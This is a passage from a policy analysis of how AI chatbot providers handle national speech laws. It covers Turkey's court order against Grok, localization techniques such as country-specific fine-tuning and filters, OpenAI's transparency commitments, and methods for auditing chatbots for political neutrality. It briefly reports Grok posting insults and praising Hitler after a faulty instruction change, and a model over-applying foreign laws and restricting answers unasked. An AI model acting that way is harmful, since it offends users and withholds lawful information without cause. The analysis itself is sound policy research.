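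Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, explain that China's Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and also restrict their training data. The legal scholar Ge Chen, who wrote the survey's chapter on China, concludes that developers must in effect exclude data that the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. No Chinese rule requires developers to apply the exclusions abroad, but a developer that trains one model for every market may do so anyway.

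The measures also require providers to report users who use the service to break the law. A provider that accepts this duty can put a user in more danger than any answer from the chatbot would.

VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) describes a new Vietnamese data security law that prohibits using AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order. A prosecutor could apply "manipulate" to a faked video of a riot or to a summary that a ministry dislikes.

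*HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* (April 2026), published by the Human Rights Foundation, reported that Russia's digital development ministry had proposed laws that could restrict or ban foreign models that send Russian users' data abroad. Open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek could still run if they kept the data in the country and used infrastructure controlled by Russian state bodies and companies. Officials said the rules would protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The foundation is an advocacy group that opposes the plan, which was still a proposal when the newsletter described it.

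If Russia adopted these rules, providers of closed models would have to move their service onto such infrastructure or lose access to the market. Moving would expose users' questions. In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese authorities account information about the journalist Shi Tao, who had sent a foreign website the government's instructions to the press about the Tiananmen anniversary. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Police would learn much more from a log of chatbot conversations than they did from Yahoo's records.

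Russia may also be finding it easier to block foreign services. According to Vesteinsson, Vladimir Putin has tightened control over internet providers so that state-approved websites stay available when the authorities shut down the rest.

### The Turkish order against Grok

In July 2025 Turkey became the first country known to have censored a chatbot's answers by court order. Grok had replied to users on X with vulgar insults about President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court approved restrictions, citing public order. Insulting the president carries one to four years in prison, but the court used an internet law that lets it block content without convicting anyone.

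The order covered about 50 posts, according to Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who tracks internet censorship in Turkey. Grok remained available in the country, although some early reports described a ban on the whole chatbot.

xAI was already dealing with a wider failure, because Grok had also praised Hitler that week. The company deleted offensive posts and apologized on 12 July. It blamed a change to Grok's code that had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, including one not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The replies that offended Turkish prosecutors therefore probably came from a fault that xAI wanted to fix anyway, so the case says little about how a provider would respond to an order against an accurate answer.

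Grok posts its replies publicly on X, where each one has an address that a court can list in an order. Private conversations have no such addresses, so to stop a chatbot from mentioning the flood-barrier invoices in them, a court would have to order the provider to suppress a subject, and the provider would have to decide how much to suppress. It would probably suppress too much, since it risks a penalty for each prohibited answer that gets through and faces no penalty for blocking lawful ones.

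Turkey has often issued orders restricting online content. Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026) reports that the country ranked last in Europe in Freedom House's latest survey of online freedom, and cites its website blocks, removal orders and criminal penalties for online speech.

### The human rights standard

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds ...". A state may restrict this freedom only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. A proportionate defamation law can meet that test, but a ban on embarrassing a minister can't, because sparing officials embarrassment is not one of the permitted purposes.

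The UN Human Rights Committee interpreted Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in General Comment 34, published in 2011. Under the comment, states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration, and an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. Heads of state are open to criticism like anyone else in politics. A state also may not stop any "information dissemination system" from publishing material merely because it criticizes the government. The committee was thinking of websites and blogs, but the phrase fits a chatbot well.

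The covenant binds only states that have joined it, including Thailand, Turkey, Vietnam and Russia. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it, and Singapore has done neither. Even in a state that has joined, a provider can't expect a local court to set aside a criminal law because a UN committee disapproves of it.

Companies have a separate standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under Principle 23, they should comply with applicable law and, where it conflicts with human rights, "seek ways to honor the principles" of those rights. According to the official commentary, they should respect those principles as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what they did. No court enforces this standard, and it doesn't require a provider to break the law, so providers have a good deal of discretion between obeying every demand and defying all of them. But a provider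 that restricts more than the law requires has a weaker claim to meeting the standard, because it has not looked for a way to honour those principles.

### What search and social media companies did

The Oversight Board argues that AI companies should learn from search engines and social networks, which have faced these conflicts for two decades. Those platforms have already made some version of most of the choices now open to a chatbot provider.

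Google opened a censored Chinese search site in 2006 and told users at the bottom of affected pages that it had removed some results. In 2010, after hackers tried to break into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google stopped censoring and sent users to its Hong Kong site.

Facebook has restricted content by country. In August 2020, under threat of legal action, it blocked people in Thailand from a group with more than a million members who discussed the monarchy. Users elsewhere could still read it, and Facebook announced that it would challenge the demand. Earlier that year, it had agreed to Vietnam's demand to restrict more "anti-state" posts. Reuters reported at the time that state telecom companies had taken Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks, badly slowing the site, until it agreed.

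Governments have also threatened staff. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed an app that Alexei Navalny's allies had built to coordinate opposition votes in Russia's parliamentary election, after Russian officials reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. A policy on free expression is little help to a manager whose colleague may soon be imprisoned, so a provider has to decide where to place staff before it faces such a threat.

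Local restrictions can also spread by accident. On 4 June 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, Microsoft's search engine Bing briefly returned no images for "tank man" anywhere in the world. Microsoft, which runs a censored version of Bing in China, blamed human error.

In guidelines that draw on this history, the Global Network Initiative asks member companies to request government demands in writing, interpret them narrowly and challenge those that conflict with human rights. A company can follow this procedure whether it runs a social network or a chatbot.

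### Five options

If a country's law forbids an accurate answer, a provider can refuse to answer everywhere or only for users in that country, leave out the forbidden facts there and add a notice, answer in full, or leave the market.

| Option | Users inside the country | Users abroad | Local staff | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse everywhere | Get no summary | Lose an answer that is lawful where they live | Face little risk | The allegation disappears from the chatbot worldwide |
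| Refuse only in the country | Get no summary | Get the full answer | Face little risk unless the government wants more | The allegation remains available abroad |
| Omit there, with a notice | Get some facts and know that others are missing | Get the full answer | Face some risk, since the notice may anger officials | The notice also documents the restriction |
| Answer in full | Get the full answer until the government blocks the service | Get the full answer | May face fines or arrest | Complete |
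| Leave the market | Need a VPN or a local chatbot | Get the full answer | Face little risk once they have left | The allegation remains available abroad |

Refusing everywhere is the easiest option to build but the hardest to defend, because it gives one government's law effect in countries whose people never accepted it. Suzor and the Board call this "censorship-by-proxy". A developer that releases a model for download can't restrict it by country, though, because it doesn't control where the copies run. If it trains the restriction into the model, it has chosen to refuse everywhere.

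To restrict an answer by country, the provider has to know where the user is. An internet address usually reveals the country, but people with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country, will appear to be abroad and can get the full answer if they want it. The provider shouldn't try to catch them unless a law obliges it to. It also shouldn't guess a user's location from language, because writing in a country's language doesn't make an emigrant subject to its courts.

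A partial answer is better than a refusal only if what remains is not misleading. Suppose a provider removes the invoices from the flood-barrier summary but keeps the denial and the closed file. Every remaining sentence is true, yet the user will probably conclude that somebody investigated a rumour and found nothing. A notice that something is missing helps but may not undo that impression. The provider has to reread the shortened answer as someone who doesn't know the omitted facts would, and remove anything that has become misleading.

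Answering in full is a reasonable policy for a provider with no office, staff or customers' money in the country, since the worst likely outcome is that its service is blocked. A provider with employees there would be putting them at risk, so they should have a say in the policy. Users may also be at risk, but a warning before the summary lets them decide whether to accept that.

A provider that leaves a country can stay honest, but its departure may change little for the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left China and Russia off their lists of supported countries, so many people there use domestic chatbots. VPNs only partly make up for this. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and found that, without further encouragement, nearly half never used it and hardly any of the others read foreign news. Students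 who received temporary encouragement to read foreign news kept reading it afterwards. People may not search for information they don't know they are missing, which is a reason to prefer a visible notice inside the country over a complete answer that few will reach.

### The argument from sovereignty

A government can reasonably ask why a company in California should choose which of that government's laws to obey. Companies follow foreign speech laws when the country is rich and democratic. Germany, for example, criminalizes Holocaust denial and has a special offence of insulting politicians, punishable by up to three years in prison. A provider that obeys those laws without complaint but treats Thailand's speech laws as illegitimate seems to be basing its decision on the country rather than on the content of the law.

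The human rights standard is only a partial answer, because some laws in democracies also conflict with it. General Comment 34 objects to laws that punish opinions about historical facts, and to heavier penalties that depend on who was insulted. A provider that uses the comment against Thailand's laws has to apply it to Germany's as well, rather than excuse them as national tradition.

Sovereignty is a good reason to take a country's laws seriously inside that country. A provider that sells subscriptions there and uses the country's courts to collect debts has accepted some obligation to its legal system. Singapore's parliament passed the law on correction orders publicly, and judges can review each order, so a provider has less reason to defy an order than to defy a police officer's demand over the phone.

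The same argument counts against applying those laws abroad, because if Thailand may decide what people read in Bangkok, Australia may decide what people read in Brisbane. The argument is also weaker where the law protects the officials who made it. In the flood-barrier country, citizens can't easily tell whether they want the insult law, because under it they can't learn, among other things, how ministers use public money.

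### The argument from partial access

A chatbot that won't discuss a government minister can still help someone understand a diagnosis or appeal an eviction. If the provider leaves the country, users lose that help, and this may not hurt the government at all. Google made a similar argument for its censored Chinese site. Elon Musk did too in May 2023, when Twitter restricted some posts in Turkey just before an election. He wrote that the alternative was having the whole service throttled.

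The argument is often correct about a single demand, when the provider withholds little compared with what it keeps available. But the same argument applies to the next demand. A provider that gave up one subject to stay in the market will have more users and revenue to lose when the government asks for a second. Facebook made its concession in Vietnam after the government had learned that slowing the site worked.

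A provider benefits from deciding in advance which demands would make it leave a jurisdiction. I expect few people would object to its leaving over an order to hand over the names of users who asked about a minister, or to state something false, such as that a court had cleared the minister. An order to remove an answer worldwide is also a reason to leave. A ban on telling users about the restriction is a closer case. The argument for staying is that users still get most of the truth, but it mostly fails here too, because users who don't know something is missing may take what they see for the whole truth.

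### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Board asks AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to everyday use, and to set a policy for demands that conflict with human rights. It wants a clear notice that names the country and the restriction whenever a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure affects an answer. It also asks companies to look for restrictive laws that their models have picked up unintentionally, and to inform the businesses that build products on those models.

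Meta set a precedent for the notice in 2024 when, on the Board's recommendation, it began telling users if it had removed their posts because of a government request. This is harder to do in a chatbot. Meta knows which post it removed, but there is no record of what a model would have written if training hadn't taught it to avoid a subject. Because models produce made-up reasons for their refusals, separate software should add the notice, using text that a person has approved, when a restriction the provider has recorded applies.

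Reporting informal pressure will be harder still, because a minister who asks privately for a favour leaves nothing to publish. Some governments make even formal orders secret. India's rules on blocking websites, for example, require confidentiality. Where the law allows, a company can still publish how many demands it received, and it can list the countries that forbid this.

The Board also noticed that all six companies whose models it tested have terms that tell users not to break local law. Read literally, these terms could make asking the flood-barrier question a violation for someone in that country. Providers could fix this by adding an exception for peaceful criticism protected by human rights law.

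It is not clear whether the companies will do any of this. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press report, mentions that several of them did not immediately reply to questions about the Board's study, but their silence on the day of publication is weak evidence of what they will do.

### The flood-barrier question, inside and outside the country

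The provider should give the full summary to users outside the country, where the insult law doesn't apply, and add a short warning if a user mentions plans to travel home.

A user inside the country should by default get the same summary, with that warning first. Prosecutors have charged an editor with insulting the state, but the charge doesn't establish that a neutral account of the invoices is illegal. The provider should consult a local lawyer and wait for a written order before it restricts anything. If it has employees in the country who could be arrested before any order arrives, it may have to restrict the answer sooner or relocate them.

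Suppose that a court then orders the provider to stop describing the invoices to people in the country. If the order covers nothing else, the chatbot could answer:

> A court order prevents this service from describing some published claims about the flood-barrier contract to users in this country, so this answer is incomplete. The ministry awarded the $240 million contract to a firm owned by the minister's brother-in-law. The minister denies wrongdoing. The barrier failed and 41 people died, but the sources this service found do not establish why.

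This version omits the closed file because mentioning it without the invoices would make it look as if the accused had been cleared. The notice comes first so that readers don't mistake the rest for a full account. It doesn't include advice to use a VPN, which may itself be illegal there, or any hint of what the claims are, since a hint could violate the order and would leave the user with a rumour.

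If the order covers the whole affair, the chatbot should decline and name the order as the reason. If the court also forbids mentioning the order, the provider should challenge that part. If the challenge fails, the provider should either stop offering answers about the country's politics there or withdraw from the country. A bare "I can't help with that" would satisfy the court, but a user whose relative died in the flood couldn't tell whether the cause was a legal ban or a technical fault.

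## Versions of a chatbot adapted to one country

A provider may build a separate version of its chatbot for one country if it has to follow that country's rules in thousands of answers or wants the government there as a customer. Many of the changes are harmless. For example, Estonian students benefit from a chatbot that writes good Estonian and can answer questions about their curriculum. But the techniques used to train a chatbot in a dialect can also train it to leave out details of an allegation against the government, such as the flood-barrier invoices.

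### How localization works

Training a new model for every country would cost too much, so providers adapt an existing one. The cheapest technique is a standing instruction, such as "Answer in Estonian and follow the national curriculum". A provider can also add documents, such as textbooks or local laws, for the chatbot to search before it answers. Location filters are separate programs that check where a user is and block or edit answers accordingly.

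Further post-training changes the model itself. The provider collects example conversations and adjusts the weights so that similar answers become more likely. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets this way, by adding "new layers" instead of retraining the model. Albergotti does not name the method, but a common one is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer of the model uses a 4,096 × 4,096 table of numbers, W. The provider trains two smaller tables, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096), and the layer then uses W + BA. W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1% of that. A provider can therefore store one addition per country and load it only for users there.

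| Technique | What it could do to the flood-barrier answer | What an outsider can detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | "Treat official decisions as final" turns the closed file into a clearance | The instruction, if the provider publishes it or the chatbot leaks it |
| Added documents | A library of ministry statements supplies the denial but no invoices | The pages the chatbot cites, but not what the library lacks |
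| Further post-training | The model stops mentioning the invoices | A difference from the global version, but not its cause |
| Filters by location | Software deletes the sentence about the invoices | The deletion, by asking from two countries |

All four can change the substance of an answer. Post-training is probably the hardest to limit to language, because example texts contain opinions as well as grammar. If the best samples of a dialect come from ministry-controlled newspapers, the model may learn their view of the ministry too, even though nobody intended it.

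Instructions about tone can also change the meaning of a summary. Suppose a provider tells its chatbot to write about officials respectfully, as formal writing in the country does. "The minister denies wrongdoing" might become "His Excellency has clarified that the payments were proper", where "clarified" implies that the denial is true.

Outsiders can find such changes only if they can use the local version. If a government gives access only to its own staff, nobody else can compare the local version's answers with those of the global version.

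### OpenAI's commitments

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI set limits on localization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. Localization may affect language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it will tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT will also identify anything added, which would include the correction notices that ministers in Singapore can order.

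These promises are unusually easy to check, but they cover less than they seem to. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the same principles but does not require them to. OpenAI reasons that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience, but this is little help in a country where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or the government blocks it.

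Under the 2025 Spec, localization should never override rules such as the one on objectivity, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February post omits those words. Together, the two documents seem to let ChatGPT leave something out when the law requires it, provided that ChatGPT discloses the omission. A court order clearly counts as a legal requirement and a minister's phone call clearly doesn't, but a vague insult law that no court has applied to a chatbot is less clear, and OpenAI's lawyers would have to decide.

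OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 post, describes a further commitment never to use system messages, the company's own standing instructions, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. Taken literally, this covers only one of the four techniques and doesn't cover accidents. The February promise is broader because it applies to localization by any technique.

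OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and reports that the red-line principles are unchanged. In the 2025 version, the red-line section contains both the limit on localization and the legal exception, so both appear to have survived. The detailed promise about notices is in the February post. The 2025 Spec has only a general commitment to more transparency when OpenAI significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example because of local laws. We therefore can't tell from the unchanged principles whether OpenAI still intends to put a notice in each response.

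According to Mowshowitz, the new version's description of the highest-ranking rules puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. This could make omissions more likely, because models can misjudge which laws apply. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cited lèse-majesté laws to a user in Australia. A model that made this mistake about the flood barrier might leave out the invoices without any order to do so, and its provider wouldn't know that a notice was due.

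### The Emirati and Estonian projects

On the day OpenAI published its commitments, the news site Semafor ran Albergotti's report that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use. It was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content.

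One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This single account of a customer's hopes doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI did have a financial reason to accommodate the UAE. A G42-backed investment firm had bought OpenAI shares the previous October, and Albergotti writes that Emirati money might prove crucial as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought another $50 billion.

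The public in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. If OpenAI does this, a resident who asks about an allegation could still find out that something is missing, while a civil servant using the government's version might not.

The relationship has since grown. In November 2026, The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* reported a series of agreements signed after Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* says the agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education, and describes a pilot in which AI helps check applications to import food while officials make the final decisions. In Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), a senior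 official says the partnership began early that year, about when the Semafor report appeared. These reports don't establish whether the version Albergotti described is in use, or what positions its answers take.

The Estonian project looks much less risky. As part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for schools and universities, OpenAI was piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporated local curricula and teaching methods. The pilot belongs to a national programme that was due to start with about 20,000 upper-secondary students in September 2025. If the curriculum is slanted, Estonian teachers and newspapers can criticize it without risking prosecution.

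Teaching methods can still affect a factual answer. A tutor that responds to questions with questions might ask the student which sources could show whether the minister stole the money. That is a good exercise for a class on evidence, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to know what happened. A school version could avoid this by teaching through questions in lessons and giving a normal summary when a student asks about the news.

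Neither project clearly falls under OpenAI's promises about consumer products, because the Emirati version is for a government and schools subscribe to ChatGPT Edu as organizations. The February post describes the Estonian pilot but gives no results. OpenAI has promised to share more of what it learns, and the most useful things to publish would be the instructions and added documents that each national version uses.

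### Other national versions

Several governments and companies have taken other routes to a national chatbot:

| Country | Project | Underlying model | Who adapts or deploys it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain Chat, launched in 2025 | ALLaM, a Saudi model | Humain, a state-owned company |
| Saudi Arabia | Nationwide use of Grok, announced in 2025 | Grok | xAI and Humain |
| El Salvador | Tutoring for more than a million pupils, announced in 2025 | Grok | xAI and the government |
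| Iceland | A pilot for teachers, announced in 2025 | Claude | Anthropic and the education ministry |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, released in 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | An Abu Dhabi university and G42 |
| India | Sarvam-M, released in 2025 | Mistral Small | Sarvam, a private company |
| Bulgaria | BgGPT | Google's Gemma 2 in later versions | INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia |

A national deal doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot adapted to that country. Iceland's pilot, for example, mainly gives teachers access to Claude and training in how to use it. Deals deserve the most scrutiny in restrictive jurisdictions where a state-owned company is involved in the product, as in Saudi Arabia.

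The last three projects use open-weight models, which anyone can download and change without asking the original developer. An adapted model can inherit one country's slant and acquire another's. K2 Think started from a Chinese model that Bladon and Bent found favored China after post-training, though further training may have weakened that preference. Adaptation can also remove restrictions. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

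Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because dissidents could share open models small enough to run on a phone. That may be true for people who look for such a model, but most others will probably use whatever their school, employer or phone provides, much as many students in Beijing ignored free access to the uncensored internet. An offline model also wouldn't know about the flood barrier unless someone had added recent reports to it.

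### An answer with a compliant notice

Suppose ChatGPT is available in the flood-barrier country, and on 3 December a court there orders OpenAI to remove the invoices from answers to local users. The notice then has to identify the type of information removed without revealing what the invoices show.

| Wording | Does it keep OpenAI's promise? | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Some content is not available in your country." | No | It gives neither the type of information nor the reason |
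| "A court order requires us to leave out some claims." | Barely | "Claims" could mean gossip or bank records |
| "A court order requires us to leave out press reports about payments." | Yes | A strict court might object to the word "payments" |
| "A court order requires us to leave out invoices for 60 million dollars." | No | It reveals what the court banned |

The third wording is the most informative one that keeps the promise. If the order permits it, the whole answer could be:

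> This answer is incomplete. A court order of 3 December, based on the law against insulting the state, requires us to leave out press reports about payments under the flood-barrier contract. We have also left out an official decision that would be misleading without those reports. The ministry awarded the $240 million contract to a firm that the minister's brother-in-law owns. The minister denies wrongdoing. The barrier failed and 41 people died, but the sources we found do not establish why.

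The third sentence goes beyond OpenAI's promise, which covers only what the law requires ChatGPT to omit. No court banned the closed file. The provider left it out to avoid misleading the user, but the user should still be told about this second omission.

Even with this notice, the user can't tell whether the missing reports contain documents or only rumours, how much money they concern, or whether anyone has verified them. The user also loses the points in the minister's favour, such as the full summary's caveats that the invoices may not be genuine and do not show who ultimately received the money. Depending on how much they trust the court, readers of the shorter answer may assume that it is hiding proof of theft or that it banned a lie, neither of which the evidence supports.

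### Recording what the chatbot leaves out

A provider can write an accurate notice only if it knows what it removed, which is a good reason to apply legal restrictions with filters rather than post-training. The model writes the full answer, and the filter compares it with a list of restrictions, each with a country, a legal basis, a date and an approved notice. The filter deletes any text a restriction covers and adds the notice. The provider can then count the deletions for a public report without keeping the names of the users who asked. It can't do this if it trains the restrictions into the model, because there are no deletions to count.

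Filters make mistakes. Albergotti points out that models are somewhat unpredictable and users can sometimes get around restrictions. A filter that looks for the word "invoices" would miss "leaked billing records". A government that finds such gaps may demand that the provider train the restriction into the model. The restriction would then be harder to get around but harder to disclose. A provider that promises notices should decide beforehand whether it would accept such a demand.

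### Whether an omission can preserve the balance of facts

Some omissions do little harm. If a law forbade naming the minister's relatives, the summary could still refer to "the minister's brother-in-law". If an official audit had reported the same payments, the chatbot could cite the audit instead of the leak, provided the order allowed it.

Choosing the remaining sentences carefully can't make up for removing the main evidence. In the made-up example used earlier, invoices like these raise the probability of theft from 5% to about 34%. A user who never hears of them has no reason to change their estimate from 5%. The notice may make the user suspicious, but it isn't good evidence of theft.

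OpenAI therefore can't obey the order without changing the balance of facts. It can only tell users that the balance has changed. The Spec's legal exception allows for this, and the February post would be more accurate if it did too.

### Whether the notice is lawful

Some governments have tolerated censorship notices, as China did when Google's censored search site told users that it had removed results. Others may object, partly because notices can reveal which subjects are censored. Someone could ask a chatbot about 500 subjects, record which answers carried a notice and publish the list. Leaving the banned content out of the notice, as OpenAI promises to do, lowers the legal risk but doesn't prevent people from compiling such a list.

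Telling users about a secret order may be an offence. A chatbot could instead show a standing notice on every answer in the country, such as "Local law limits what this service can tell you about the authorities." The notice would appear whether or not a secret order existed, so it wouldn't reveal one. Some internet companies have tried a related device called a warrant canary, a regular statement that the company has received no secret orders. The company stops publishing the statement when an order arrives. A court could still treat either device as an evasion.

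A standing notice wouldn't meet OpenAI's promise to identify what is missing from each response, and users would soon stop reading it. But it is still better than nothing where the law forbids a specific notice. If the law forbids even a general notice, the provider can't keep its promise in that country.

### When a government or partner does the adapting

According to Newsroom America's summary of the new Spec, OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, and developers direct their own applications within those boundaries. A ministry that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models is a developer in this sense, and could add a hidden instruction never to mention the invoices.

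The ministry would bear most of the responsibility for the omission because it chose to leave the information out. But OpenAI's red-line principles apply to every deployment, and they rule out using its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Whether the ministry's chatbot violates these principles depends largely on who uses it and what they think it is. Drafting statements with a chatbot is ordinary work for a press office, but a public chatbot that seems independent and hides evidence against a minister misleads citizens about how their government spends their money.

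Under Principle 13 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. It should also try to prevent harm that is directly linked to its products through a business partner, even if it didn't contribute to that harm. A provider whose engineers post-trained a model to follow the monarchy's line would be contributing to the harm. A provider that sold ordinary access to a ministry, which then instructed the model to do so itself, might be only linked to the harm, but it should still act once it found out.

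A provider can act only if its contract allows it to. Before handing a model to a government, it could require the government to tell users who adapted the chatbot, publish the chatbot's standing instructions and let outside researchers test it. The provider would also need the right to end the service, and to be willing to lose the revenue. The developer of an open-weight model has much less control. It can put conditions in the licence but can't withdraw copies that a government has already downloaded, so whoever runs such a copy is responsible for what the chatbot omits.

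## Auditing a chatbot for neutrality

To find out whether a chatbot treats governments equally, an auditor has to compare its answers to many paired prompts. A single conversation isn't enough, because if an answer about the flood barrier leaves out the invoices, the cause could be a court order, a poor search or chance.

### Writing the dossiers

A dossier is a small set of documents about one allegation. The chatbot receives it with the user's question. For the flood barrier, it would contain the entry in the contract register, the newsroom's report on the invoices, the minister's denial, the anti-corruption office's notice, the charge against the editor and a news report on the deaths. Every version contains the same evidence, so two answers can't differ because one scandal is better documented than another.

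The auditor then changes one feature at a time:

| Feature | Possible versions | What a difference might reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | Real and invented, permissive and restrictive | Gentler treatment of some governments |
| Office accused | Minister, monarch, mayor, opposition leader | Taboos about particular offices |
| Language | The country's own, English, a neighbour's | Slant from the training text in one language |
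| User's location | Inside the country, abroad | Filters by location |
| Product version | Consumer app, developers' interface, national version | Restrictions that the provider added to one product |

Testing every combination of 20 countries, 4 offices, 5 languages, 3 locations and 3 products would take 3,600 versions of each dossier. Changing one feature at a time from a single base version takes only 31. This method misses restrictions that depend on a combination of features, such as a filter that works only in the local language inside the country, so the auditor should also test the few combinations that a government would be most likely to want restricted.

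The strength of the evidence should vary too. One version might contain only an anonymous rumour, another the leaked invoices and another a conviction by an independent court. A good chatbot's answers would change a lot between these versions but hardly at all when only the country changes.

Invented countries help to explain why a chatbot refuses more often for restrictive jurisdictions. A chatbot may have good reason to trust an anti-corruption office in one real country more than its counterpart in another, even if the dossier describes them identically. It can't have such a reason when the countries exist only in the dossier. If the difference in refusals appears only among the real countries, the chatbot is probably reacting to something it learned about particular countries. If the difference also appears among the invented ones, the dossier's description of the speech law is probably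 enough to cause it. Equal treatment of invented countries doesn't show that a chatbot is neutral, though, because models can be more lenient about fictional places, as Liu and colleagues found.

In dossiers about real countries, the accused should have an invented name, because a false accusation against a real minister could be defamatory if the test files leaked. The auditor can also set the case in the future so that it doesn't clash with real events. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used future scenarios to test how models judge conflicts between states, but some models rejected a scenario as untrue for one country and accepted it for another. Explicitly telling the models to accept the premise reduced uneven treatment in three of the seven models. An auditor could run each dossier with and without such an instruction.

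The auditor should vary the user's location by renting servers in the country, if that is legal there, rather than by asking residents to type accusations against their ministers.

A dossier can show how a chatbot writes from given evidence but not how it searches for evidence. The auditor also needs questions about real allegations with a well-documented history, such as the 1MDB case, and a dated list of facts for each allegation. These questions can't isolate the effect of the country on the chatbot's answers, because no two real scandals have the same evidence.

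### Scoring the answers

| Measure | What the grader decides | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Whether the answer declines the request, openly or by dodging it | Yes or no |
| Material facts | Which facts on the auditor's list the answer includes | Share of the list |
| Status | Whether each claim appears at the stage it has reached | Share of claims |
| Attribution | Whether the user can tell who makes each allegation | Share of allegations |
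| Denial | Whether the answer reports it, in a neutral verb | Yes or no |
| Valence | How favourable the wording is to the government, given the evidence | −2 to +2, with 0 as fair |
| Notice of omission | Whether an answer that leaves out a material fact tells the user that something is missing | Yes or no |

The auditor writes the list of material facts before seeing any answers. For the flood barrier, the list could have seven entries: the contract and its price, the family tie, the invoices, the lack of an independent ruling, the file closed without reasons, the charge against the editor, and the 41 deaths with no established cause. Graders should also mark every statement that has no basis in the dossier, to catch fabrications.

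Refusals complicate the other scores because a refusal contains no facts to count. Leaving refusals out inflates the scores of a chatbot that answers only the easy requests. Auditors can help correct for this by also reporting the share of all requests that received a complete answer. A chatbot that refuses 40% of requests and gives complete answers to 90% of the rest has completely answered only 54% of all requests.

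The auditor should report the seven scores separately, because in a single total a neutral tone could make up for missing invoices. The auditor should also report the spread of valence alongside the average, because a chatbot that flatters one minister by a point and disparages another by a point has an average of zero.

### Tests built for American party politics

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair are requests for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A model judge checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records refusals and whether the responses acknowledge opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude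 Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives newer results. Without standing instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion, neither of which much resembles summarizing an allegation.

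Anthropic acknowledges that it tested mainly current US politics, with one short prompt at a time. Its prompt pairs would also need a different structure for allegations. It makes more sense to keep the accusation the same and change the country than to pair "argue that the minister stole the money" with "argue that the minister is innocent", because rewarding two equally strong essays would encourage false balance.

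OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also starts from American politics. The test has about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each worded five ways, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst results for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

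OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

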